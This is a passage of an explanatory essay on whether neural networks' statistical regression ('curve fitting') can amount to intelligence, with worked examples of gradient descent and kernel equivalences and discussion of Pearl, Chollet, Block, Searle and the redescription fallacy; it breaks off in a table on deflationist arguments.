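# Is Statistical Regression Enough for Intelligence? The Curve-Fitting Objection to Neural Networks and Its Replies

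## The claim, and the sense in which a neural network is regression

The curve-fitting objection is a criticism of artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. Critics argue that a neural network only adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match recorded data, much as a statistician draws a line through points on a graph, and that finding correlations this way is not intelligence. Statisticians call this process regression, and "curve fitting" is an informal name for it. Many defenders of neural networks accept the description but deny that it settles what the networks can do.

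The best-known version comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2011, largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said in 2018, quoted in the introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. Pearl argues that associations in data cannot by themselves answer questions about causes. In the same interview, he said he was very impressed by the results, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

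The usual reply is that brains also run on simple processes, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot think. The blogger Scott Alexander gave a version of this reply in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He argues that a brain organises itself by predicting the next piece of sensory input and then adjusting its connections to predict better, so a person is a predictor at the same level of description as a language model is. The idea that brains learn chiefly in this way is still a hypothesis, though a respectable one, and Alexander himself calls the likeness close but not exact.

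Part of the trouble is that "sufficient for intelligence" can mean three things. It can mean that a fitted function could produce intelligent behaviour, however the function was obtained; that training on the data people actually have would find such a function; or that a machine with such a function, behaving as well as anyone could wish, would count as intelligent. A yes to any of these leaves the others open. The comparison with brains mostly concerns what is possible, since simple processes have produced intelligence at least once. It doesn't show that fitting a network to text will do so again. Pearl's complaint is about what can be learned from a certain kind of data, so he and his opponents could both be right.

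### Fitting a line

Regression starts from a model with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The simplest model is a straight line, y = mx + c, whose parameters are the slope m and the intercept c. No straight line passes through all three of the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), so fitting a line requires a measure of how badly it misses them. This measure is called the loss, and it is traditionally the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. The line with the smallest loss is approximately y = 1.5x + 0.33. It predicts 1.83, 3.33 and 4.83 for the three recorded inputs, with a loss of about 0.17. It also predicts 6.33 for x = 4, an input that is not in the data.

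Neural networks in general allow no such direct calculation. Engineers use gradient descent instead, which changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and then repeats. It works on the line as well. Begin with slope 0 and intercept 0. The line predicts 0 everywhere, and the loss is 2² + 3² + 5² = 38. Next work out how fast the loss changes as each parameter grows:

- for the slope, −2 × (1×2 + 2×3 + 3×5) = −46;
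- for the intercept, −2 × (2 + 3 + 5) = −20.

Both numbers are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the slope moves to 0.46 and the intercept to 0.2, and the loss drops from 38 to about 17. A second step lowers the loss to about 7.7. After several hundred steps, the line is hard to distinguish from the best-fitting line.

All of this is training. Applying the finished line to a new x is inference, and it changes no parameter.

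### From the line to a language model

Suppose the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a patient has a disease. A straight line is a poor model of the probability because it goes above 1 and below 0. Logistic regression still computes a weighted sum of the inputs, but converts this score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. With more than two outcomes, the model computes a score for each, raises e to each score, and divides each result by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Statisticians call this multinomial logistic regression.

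The word "regression" applies to neural networks in its exact statistical sense. A regression function gives the average outcome for each value of the inputs. When the outcome falls into classes, this average is the list of class probabilities. Cheng, Matloff and colleagues (2018) use the term this way for both cases in *Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets*.

In ordinary logistic regression, a person decides what goes into the weighted sum. If risk rises with the square of age, or only when two symptoms occur together, the person has to add the square or the product as an input. A neural network constructs such inputs in its hidden layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns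 negative ones into 0. Adding two such units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), gives a V with its point at zero. The last layer then performs a linear or logistic regression on the previous layer's outputs, which are the network's features. Gradient descent sets the weights that produce these features together with the weights that use them.

A large language model is a big network of this general type. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The hidden layers turn the text into a long list of numbers. The final layer uses that list to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the formula just given converts the scores into probabilities. If everything before the final layer is held fixed, the part that remains to be fitted is a multinomial logistic regression with tens of thousands of possible outcomes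 or more. Training data are easy to come by because every position in every document supplies a case, with the preceding text as the input and the token that followed as the recorded outcome.

The language model's loss differs from the line's, but the idea is the same. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for each token is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability the model gave to the true token, measured in bits. It is 2 bits if that probability was 0.25, 1 bit if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1. Minimising the total loss amounts to maximum likelihood, the standard statistical rule of choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If three successive tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, and the losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits add up to 6 bits, which is the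 base-2 logarithm of 64. The smallest total loss therefore goes with the largest product. Least squares is an instance of the same rule, for outcomes that scatter around the line in a bell curve. The corrections made during training are also similar. For the line, each point corrects the parameters in proportion to the prediction minus the recorded value. For the language model, each token's score is corrected in proportion to its predicted probability minus the recorded value, which is 1 if that token occurred and 0 otherwise.

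Pretraining, the first and longest phase of building a language model, is therefore literally regression. Lin (2026) grants this in *Six misconceptions about large language models* and describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context.

### Polynomials, flat pieces and kernels

Statisticians noticed this early. Warren Sarle, of the statistical software company SAS, wrote that multilayer perceptrons, the standard networks of the day, were "nothing more than nonlinear regression and discriminant models" (discriminant models sort cases into classes). In *Neural Networks and Statistical Models*, Sarle (1994) translated the engineers' vocabulary into that of statistics ("learning" became estimation) and added that surprisingly accurate predictions did not make a network intelligent in the usual sense. He also noted that networks rarely had more than a few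 thousand units, while a brain has some hundred billion neurons, a comparison that is now out of date. *Neural Networks* (Cheng and Titterington, 1994), a friendlier review for statisticians, traced the links between the two fields and urged joint research.

A later post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019), again classes neural networks as a special case of statistical models, typically a layered logistic regression with unobserved parameters. The post distinguishes them from other statistical models by how their parameters are estimated. A statistician would like to explore all the parameter values compatible with the data, but this is infeasible for a neural network, so practitioners use approximate methods and judge them by how well they predict.

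Three more recent results describe the fitted function itself.

Matloff and his co-authors claim that conventional networks are polynomial regression. For example, if the nonlinear step is squaring, the first hidden layer gives quadratic functions of the inputs, the second gives polynomials of degree four, and the third gives polynomials of degree eight. With any polynomial step, the network computes a polynomial exactly. With other smooth steps, it approximates one within a bounded range, and with ReLU the polynomial is piecewise. Matloff and his co-authors call this reasoning informal and limit it to general feedforward networks, in which information passes straight from input to output, leaving aside the specialised designs for images and text.

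From this they predicted that the outputs of a network's later layers would duplicate one another, as high-degree polynomial terms tend to do. In a test on images of handwritten digits, with ten units per layer, the average of a standard index of duplication rose from 3.4 in the first layer to 15 in the second and over ten trillion in the third. The rise from the first layer to the second fits the prediction. The third-layer figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten outputs of a digit classifier are normally probabilities that sum to 1, so any nine of them determine the tenth.

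The polynomial description doesn't specify which polynomials a network can represent. One of the networks in that test had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units, ten outputs and 55,050 parameters. With squaring as the nonlinear step, each output would be a polynomial of degree four in 784 variables, and the general polynomial of that kind has about 16 billion coefficients. The network can represent only a small subset of these polynomials, and which ones are in the subset determines what it will learn from a given set of data. Cheng and colleagues found that polynomial regression did at least as well as networks on every data set they tried, but they used polynomials of low degree, mostly on tabular data.

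A ReLU unit is linear on either side of its kink, so a ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and applies a separate linear formula in each, with the pieces joined at the edges. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) illustrates this with a network of about 700 parameters, trained on 262,144 sample points to reproduce a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The network reproduces both in flat facets. Freeborn writes that, in a literal sense, neural networks "really are sophisticated curve fitters", and that all a network has learned about the world consists in how it places such facets. He still argues that networks often have some understanding. The facets are exact only for networks that use ReLU or similar piecewise linear functions. The networks behind language models also multiply features by one another and use smooth functions,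 so their surfaces curve.

The most ambitious of the identities concerns kernel machines, which predict by comparison with stored examples. A kernel is a function K that measures the similarity of two inputs, and the machine adds up contributions from the training examples x₁, x₂ and so on:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that in most applications a person picks K beforehand, and the examples closest to the new input largely determine the answer.

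The line from earlier can take this form. Its prediction at x changes at rate x as the slope changes and at rate 1 as the intercept changes. Multiplying the corresponding rates for two inputs and adding the products gives a measure of their similarity, K(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. After the first training step, the line predicted 0.46 × 4 + 0.2 = 2.04 at x = 4. The same prediction is the sum of contributions from the three training examples, each equal to 0.02 times the example's error times its similarity to 4. These contributions are 0.02 × 2 × 5 = 0.20, 0.02 × 3 × 9 = 0.54 and 0.02 × 5 × 13 = 1.30.

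Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a general version. The rate at which a network's output changes with each weight depends on the current weights, so the similarity of two inputs shifts during training. Domingos adds up this similarity along the path the weights follow and calls the total the path kernel. Two inputs are alike by this measure if the weight changes that moved the output for one also moved the output for the other, so inputs that look very different can be close. He concludes that deep networks are in effect superpositions of their training examples, and he doubts the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data. He argues that gradient descent only selects from features that the network's design fixed in advance.

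The proof has limits, some of which Domingos states himself. It assumes infinitely small training steps, and it lets the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the new input x, which the usual definition of a kernel machine forbids. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023), Bell, Geyer and colleagues observe that the construction yields an ensemble of kernel machines with no single kernel to inspect, and they measured a considerable gap between the idealised path and the steps engineers take in practice. Their own version is exact for steps of ordinary size, but it needs one kernel machine for each training step unless the derivative of the loss stays constant during training, which they argue is the case for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), Guo, He and Morel extended the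 result to common randomised training methods, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Their formula gives the network's average output over the randomness, with an error that shrinks with the step size, but its assumptions exclude ReLU.

This only partly supports the picture of a network as a store of examples. Guo and colleagues still use the language of memory, with predictions retrieved by learned similarity, but they also point out that the best networks beat kernel machines whose kernel comes from random, untrained weights, and by wide margins. The similarity measure is therefore learned in training, and it accounts for much of the networks' success. The kernel form also doesn't distinguish memorisation from generalisation, because the theorem covers every differentiable model trained by gradient descent, including one that has learned a general rule. For example,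 the fitted line can be written as a weighted sum over three stored points or as the rule "multiply by 1.5 and add one third".

### Where the description stops being complete

Learned features are the first thing the word "regression" leaves out. In a textbook regression, a person chooses the variables and knows what they mean before the fitting starts. A deep network also ends in a regression, but it learns the variables for that regression during training. The architecture limits which features it can learn, as Domingos would point out, but knowing those limits doesn't tell us which features a particular network learned.

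Reinforcement learning departs further from textbook regression because it has no fixed table of recorded data. A program acts and receives a reward, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest version, the update for an answer the model has produced is the cross-entropy update for that answer multiplied by its reward. Each step still uses the arithmetic of regression, but the cases are the program's own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned from no human games. It played against itself, and a search through possible continuations produced better move probabilities than the network's first guess. Training then fitted the network to those probabilities by cross-entropy, and to the eventual winner by squared error. Both are standard statistical losses, but the targets did not exist until the program had played. Language models undergo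 reinforcement learning too, often with rewards derived from human preferences between answers. As Lin stresses, this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge from pretraining, so the result is no longer a fit to text alone.

At inference, a language model runs once per token, and each token it produces becomes part of the next input. It can therefore write out intermediate steps and build on them. The surrounding software can also treat some of the output as commands, run a search or a piece of code, and add the result to the text the model reads. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a system that gave a language model access to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The databases held the answers, but the system still had to pose the right queries and use the results, and a description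 of the fitted function alone does not cover that process.

Lin lists "just next-token prediction" as one of six misconceptions about language models, each of which overextends something true. Lin uses four distinctions to locate the mistakes: between the training objective and the deployed system; between the distribution a model has learned and particular samples from it; between three places that can hold information (the weights, the current text and outside storage); and between competence at tasks and agency.

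| Misconception | What is true in it | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | Pretraining is next-token prediction | The training objective and the deployed system |
| They give the average of the internet | They learn a distribution over continuations | The whole distribution and a sample drawn with cautious settings |
| They just memorise the training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Compressed patterns in the weights and stored text |
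| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, while products may keep records | Weights, current text and outside storage |
| Later training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Separate filters do exist | Changes to the weights and filters around the model |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They are competent at many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence and agency |

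This is a conceptual scheme, not an experiment. Its last row depends on Lin's contested assumption that current models lack human-like understanding, but the row on autocomplete holds without it.

That row also points to a distinction that applies to every neural network, with or without tools: training has an objective, a procedure and a result. The objective is the loss. The procedure is gradient descent, including the choices of data, step size and starting point. The result is the function that the final weights compute. For the line through three points, the objective almost entirely determines the result, because the loss has a single lowest point and any sound procedure ends there. In a large network, many settings of the weights have equally low training loss but compute different functions, so the loss alone doesn't determine the result. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang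 and colleagues, which showed that modern networks could fit randomly assigned labels perfectly by storing noise. When the labels were real, the same designs also reached low loss, but they learned regularities that generalised well.

"Next-token prediction" names the training objective. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an online record in which a physics student asks a professor a question, and the professor thinks for a while and then answers. A program has to anticipate the physics to predict the professor's words, and the page concludes that predicting tokens requires understanding the world. This is a sound point about what very good prediction would take, but it does not establish what any given model does. A model can greatly lower its loss on such a record by getting the grammar and the professor's manner right. Whether it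 also computes the physics depends on the function that training found.

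## What is meant by intelligence when it is denied or claimed

Even if training did find a function that works out the physics behind the professor's answer, some critics would still deny that the network was intelligent, and no further test of its physics would change their minds. "Intelligence" in this dispute can mean at least three things: success across many tasks, the process behind the success (how a system learned, or how it arrives at an answer), and understanding, or having a mind at all. People who care only about results have no reason to ask how a program gets them, and those who believe that no computer can understand anything can accept every test score without calling the program intelligent.

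### Performance

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since he conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason.

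The result of a Turing test depends on the judge. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) describes a 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a judge who made the opposite mistake and took a person for a machine, believing that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

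Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that needed no judge. They collected definitions from psychologists and summed them up as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. A game of chess is one example.
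- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ adds up the results over all computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

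A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 13-bit environment has a weight of 1/8,192. Earning half the available reward in the 10-bit environment therefore adds as much to the total as earning all of it in four 13-bit environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one, because such a program can find at least some pattern in many environments.

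The weights reflect Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the intelligence-test question of what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formulas 2k and 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 both fit all four numbers, but the first gives 10 as the next number and the second gives 58. Legg and Hutter count choosing the simpler formula as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because a sum over infinitely many environments needs unequal weights, and different weights can produce different rankings of the same agents.

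Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. The usable evidence for intelligence in this sense is therefore results on many varied tasks. The formula also has no term for the agent's internal workings, so anyone who accepts the definition would have to find tasks on which regression does badly to argue that it is not intelligent.

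One of the tests that Legg and Hutter survey closely resembles the training of a language model. Matthew Mahoney proposed replacing Turing's test with text compression. People guessing the next letter of an English text can compress it to about 1 bit per character, while the best programs of the time needed about 1.5. Compressing text is mathematically equivalent to predicting it, so Mahoney's score is equivalent to the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. Legg and Hutter agreed that extremely good compression of dialogue would imply the ability to pass Turing's test, but were not sure that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose intelligence.

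### Efficiency in learning

A high score may be little evidence of how a system acquired its skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it is to generalize from that experience to new cases.

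Chollet uses this definition to explain why people infer too much from machine performance. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. A chess program may have no such ability. His more recent example is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play in the team video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. It also played with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

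Legg and Hutter also give credit for quick learning, since an agent that soon works out the rules of an environment has more time to collect rewards. If an agent comes with the rules built in, Legg and Hutter would count that head start in its favour, whereas Chollet would discount it.

Chollet's definition also changes what people should measure. For a game-playing network, he calls the training algorithm the "intelligent system" and the finished network a "skill program", a frozen product of the learning. A critic can therefore accept everything the finished network does and still say that the learning behind it was inefficient. The division is less clear for language models, because a finished model can itself learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

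To measure intelligence in this sense, researchers need tasks for which neither the system nor its developers have prepared, and they must compare learners with similar starting knowledge. A language model's training data are so vast that it is hard to know which tasks are new to it. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC for this purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet wanted a definition that would direct research towards flexible systems, and he doesn't claim that his is the one true definition.

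### Block's lookup machine

Block imagines a machine that can hold a sensible conversation on anything, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly, and the machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and it continues this way for each later reply.

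Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of 20 words, so a table with one reply for each string would need roughly as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, but the number of possible conversations is still enormous because each contains many sentences. Block considers an objection that supposes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replies that the size doesn't matter, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, and one conceivable machine with that capacity but without intelligence is enough to refute it.

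Most people share Block's verdict that the machine is unintelligent, for two possible reasons. The first is that the programmers did all the thinking. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and so plays brilliantly without any skill at chess. But Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, with no programmers. He bases his verdict on the second reason, which is how elementary the machine's processing is. It only matches the text so far against a list and reads off the next line.

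Not everyone accepts Block's argument. Legg and Hutter do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal process. Another suggestion, which Block credits to Daniel Dennett, would require an intelligent system to reply sensibly without needing resources that multiply at every step. Block points out that this concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on how the system works inside.

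If Block is right, a system can fail to be intelligent because of how it produces its behaviour. But he does not hold that all intelligence needs the same kind of process, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians merely because their minds worked differently. He also expects that people who built an intelligent machine would give it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he says that its intelligence would then be its own and not its designers'. His example is an objection to machines that look up their responses, and it gives no reason to deny that a machine is intelligent because it acquired its abilities by fitting.

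Whether a trained network resembles the lookup machine depends partly on size. A network with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A table for the 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences in the objection to Block would need over sixty times as much, even at one bit per sentence, and a table for whole conversations would be vastly larger. A network that replies sensibly to most of the sentences people invent therefore can't store a separate reply for each. It has to use regularities that many inputs share. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop (2021) reports a similar argument by Pearl, that because a complete table is impossible, a machine that answers well needs an efficient representation of its subject.

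The size comparison rules out only a complete table. Block suggests that a modest store of conversations, combined with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program, might do as well as most people in a test of limited length. Chollet compares deep learning to a table that finds the most similar stored case and returns its answer. With enough examples, such a table can reach any level of skill at a video game, but it never gets better at handling unfamiliar situations.

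Much depends here on what "similar" means. Chollet's table uses a fixed measure of similarity, whereas a network learns its own, as the work on kernel machines showed. Chollet was writing about the networks of 2019, and he allowed that their successors might generalise more strongly. The comparison with Block's machine is fair when a network reproduces a training passage word for word. In other cases, the evidence has to come from the network's performance on unfamiliar inputs and from its internal computations.

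### Understanding

The most famous argument against machine understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Searle imagines himself alone in a room with piles of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. Following the rules, he matches the symbols by shape and passes other symbols out. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

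The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also contains the rule book and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is not conclusive, because a process he carries out in his head might have a capacity he would not notice or report as his own. Bishop sides with Searle and argues that he could send out a suitable reply to a joke in Chinese but would never find the joke funny. This argument appeals to felt experience, and whether all understanding requires felt experience is an open question.

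Block doesn't accept that Searle's argument covers every program, though his own may look similar. He thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and he warns that intuitions about such cases are easy to sway. He reports the philosopher William Lycan's example of a molecule-sized observer inside a human brain, who would see only molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that they amounted to anyone's experience.

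Bishop's own conclusion is that computation of any kind cannot understand anything. Besides the Chinese room, he relies on two arguments:

- **Gödel's theorem.** Any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that mathematicians can see the truth of such a statement, so their understanding cannot be computation. Critics commonly reply that mathematicians would first have to know that their own methods are consistent.
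- **Dancing with Pixies.** Over any limited period, Bishop argues, one can match the states of any open physical system, step by step, to a single run of a program. If running the program were enough for conscious experience, consciousness would be everywhere, which he finds implausible. Critics reply that a program also determines what would have happened with other inputs, and the match leaves this out.

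If these arguments work, they work against every program, so they are not objections to regression in particular. Searle developed his in response to story-understanding programs that researchers at Yale had built on explicit theories of human knowledge, and Bishop aims his at Pearl's proposal to give machines causal reasoning. Replacing regression with logic or causal diagrams would therefore not answer either argument.

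Bishop has a separate doubt about regression. Neural networks represent things as points in a mathematical space, and he asks what natural ordering there could be between "banana" and "door". But language models, with considerable success, represent each word as a long list of numbers, which can place two words close together in some respects and far apart in others without putting them in any single order. Bishop also describes failures, such as Apple's assistant Siri accepting "a liter of books" for a shopping list. These are failures of performance, and in his view a program that never made them would understand no more than Siri does.

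Test scores cannot settle whether a machine understands in Searle's sense, because he assumes from the start that its answers are perfect. Inspecting the program cannot settle it either if no program could be enough for understanding. A better account of what meaning and consciousness require would bear on the question. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it makes a measurable difference to performance, in which case it is already included in their formula. Freeborn uses a more modest notion of understanding than Searle's and thinks that networks often have some. Evidence about their inner workings can bear on that claim.

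### Which sense each argument needs

| Argument | Sense of intelligence | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Associations alone cannot answer questions about causes | Performance | Proofs and tests concerning the effects of interventions |
| Networks fail outside the range of their training data | Performance and learning | Results on unfamiliar cases |
| Networks need far more experience than people | Learning | Speed of learning from similar starting knowledge |
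| Networks only look up stored answers | Process | Signs of memorisation, and study of what the network computes |
| Brains also run on simple processes | Process | Whether a simple mechanism rules out intelligence |
| No computation can understand | Understanding | Theories of meaning and consciousness |

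## From "it is only regression" to "it is not intelligent"

Written out, the curve-fitting objection is a short argument:

1. A neural network performs regression.
2. Regression is not intelligence.
3. So a neural network is not intelligent.

Pretraining is regression, so the first premise is close enough to true, although reinforcement learning and tools complicate it. The problem is the second premise, which has two meanings.

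"Regression is not intelligence" may mean that performing regression is not what makes a thing intelligent. That is plausible, since a line fitted to three points is a regression and nobody thinks it intelligent. But it doesn't follow that neural networks are not intelligent, because a network that performs regression could still be intelligent because of what its fitted function computes. The premise may instead mean that nothing that performs regression is intelligent. The conclusion then follows, but only because the premise already assumes it, since neural networks are among the things that perform regression.

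Taken literally, the sweeping version is also false, because a statistician who fits a line by hand is intelligent and performs regression. Critics would answer that a network does *only* regression, but "only" has the same problem. If it means that regression describes everything that happens in training, other descriptions may also be true. If it means that nothing else, such as reasoning, goes on, the mathematics of fitting doesn't establish that.

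A more cautious critic could claim only that a neural network is unlikely to be intelligent, because most regressions, such as one that predicts house prices from floor area, show no sign of intelligence. This is a fair presumption about a network that nobody has examined, but it counts for less once there is evidence about the particular network. Similarly, most animals can't do algebra, but that gives us little reason to doubt that someone who has just solved an equation can.

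The same three-step argument can be made about brains. Neurons signal by letting charged atoms, or ions, flow through their membranes; ion flow is not intelligence; so a brain is not intelligent. Both premises are true if the second means that ion flow is not what makes a thing intelligent, since kidney cells also move ions across their membranes. But the conclusion is false, so this form of argument is invalid, whether or not neural networks are intelligent. A critic may object that ion flow is a physical medium for many different processes, whereas regression is a mathematical operation that may restrict what a network can compute. That could be right, but the restriction is an extra premise, and the critic has to show that it exists.

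Some defenders of neural networks go further and claim that people are predictors too. The linguist Emily Bender, who helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, objects to this in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She quotes a 2022 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", which she sees as an attempt to deflect criticism. She argues that the idea of the brain as a computer is a metaphor, like Descartes's comparison of the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer's to a piano, and twentieth-century scientists' to telecommunications wiring. In a lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she lists this metaphor among the ways in which AI research and sales dehumanise people. Her objection is a good reason not to assume that brains and networks do the same thing. It doesn't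 affect the ion argument, which requires only that people are intelligent and that their neurons work by ion flow.

### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of mistake the "redescription fallacy". Critics commit it when they argue that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can also be described in less abstract and less flattering terms, such as "statistical calculations", "linear algebra" or "next-token prediction". The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

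Millière and Buckner accept an argument from a low-level description if it comes with evidence that a system of that kind is inherently incapable of having the capacity in question. For example, no straight line computes absolute values. Any line that gives 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1 is flat, so it also gives 1 at x = 0, where the absolute value is 0. "It is only a straight line" is therefore a good reason to conclude that a model cannot compute absolute values. However, a network with two ReLU units can produce the V described earlier, which is exactly the absolute value function. Fitting either the line or the network to data is regression, so this limit applies to straight lines but not to regression in general.

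In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made an argument of the required kind. They held that thought is systematic, so that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They argued that neural networks lack the structured representations this requires, unless the networks merely implement a system of symbols and rules. Because the argument named a capacity, researchers could test it. Millière and Buckner report that networks at first did rather badly when they had to recombine familiar words into new commands, but that many networks built on the transformer, the design behind current language models, later reached good to perfect accuracy. Some of these needed changes to the design or additional training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers can still say that the successful networks have come to implement symbols and rules, but this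 would explain how the networks recombine words and so concede that they can do it.

Millière and Buckner think that a network's design, training objective, size and training data are often not enough to settle such questions. Researchers also need to know how the trained model behaves and, because of machines like Block's, what it computes inside. They suggest taking the critics' description of a language model as a lookup machine as a starting hypothesis, then looking for evidence against it. Animal psychologists have long worked this way, trying to explain an animal's behaviour by reflexes and simple conditioning before crediting it with anything more.

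### Arguments from a model's history

Many critics make a subtler argument than the three-step one. They think that once we know how a model came to produce its answers, those answers are no longer evidence of a mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments of this type. Two of the four co-authors work at Google, which sells language models, but readers can check their reasoning step by step.

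Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues start from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's idea that if you had exchanged letters with a pen pal for a lifetime, you wouldn't need to see them to conclude that they had a mind. The researchers infer that we should credit an apparently thinking correspondent with a mind unless we have a special reason to think that appearances mislead. A model's causal history might be such a reason. Some critics use this history to argue that we don't need mental states to explain the behaviour, because something else already explains it. Others argue that the history rules mental states out. Either argument can start from how the model was trained or from how it works now.

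| Starting point | Mental states are superfluous | Mental states are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Models learn from people's descriptions of their experiences. This fully explains why models produce similar descriptions, which are therefore no evidence of consciousness. | Understanding language requires a history of communicating with other speakers, and models have a history of predicting words instead. |
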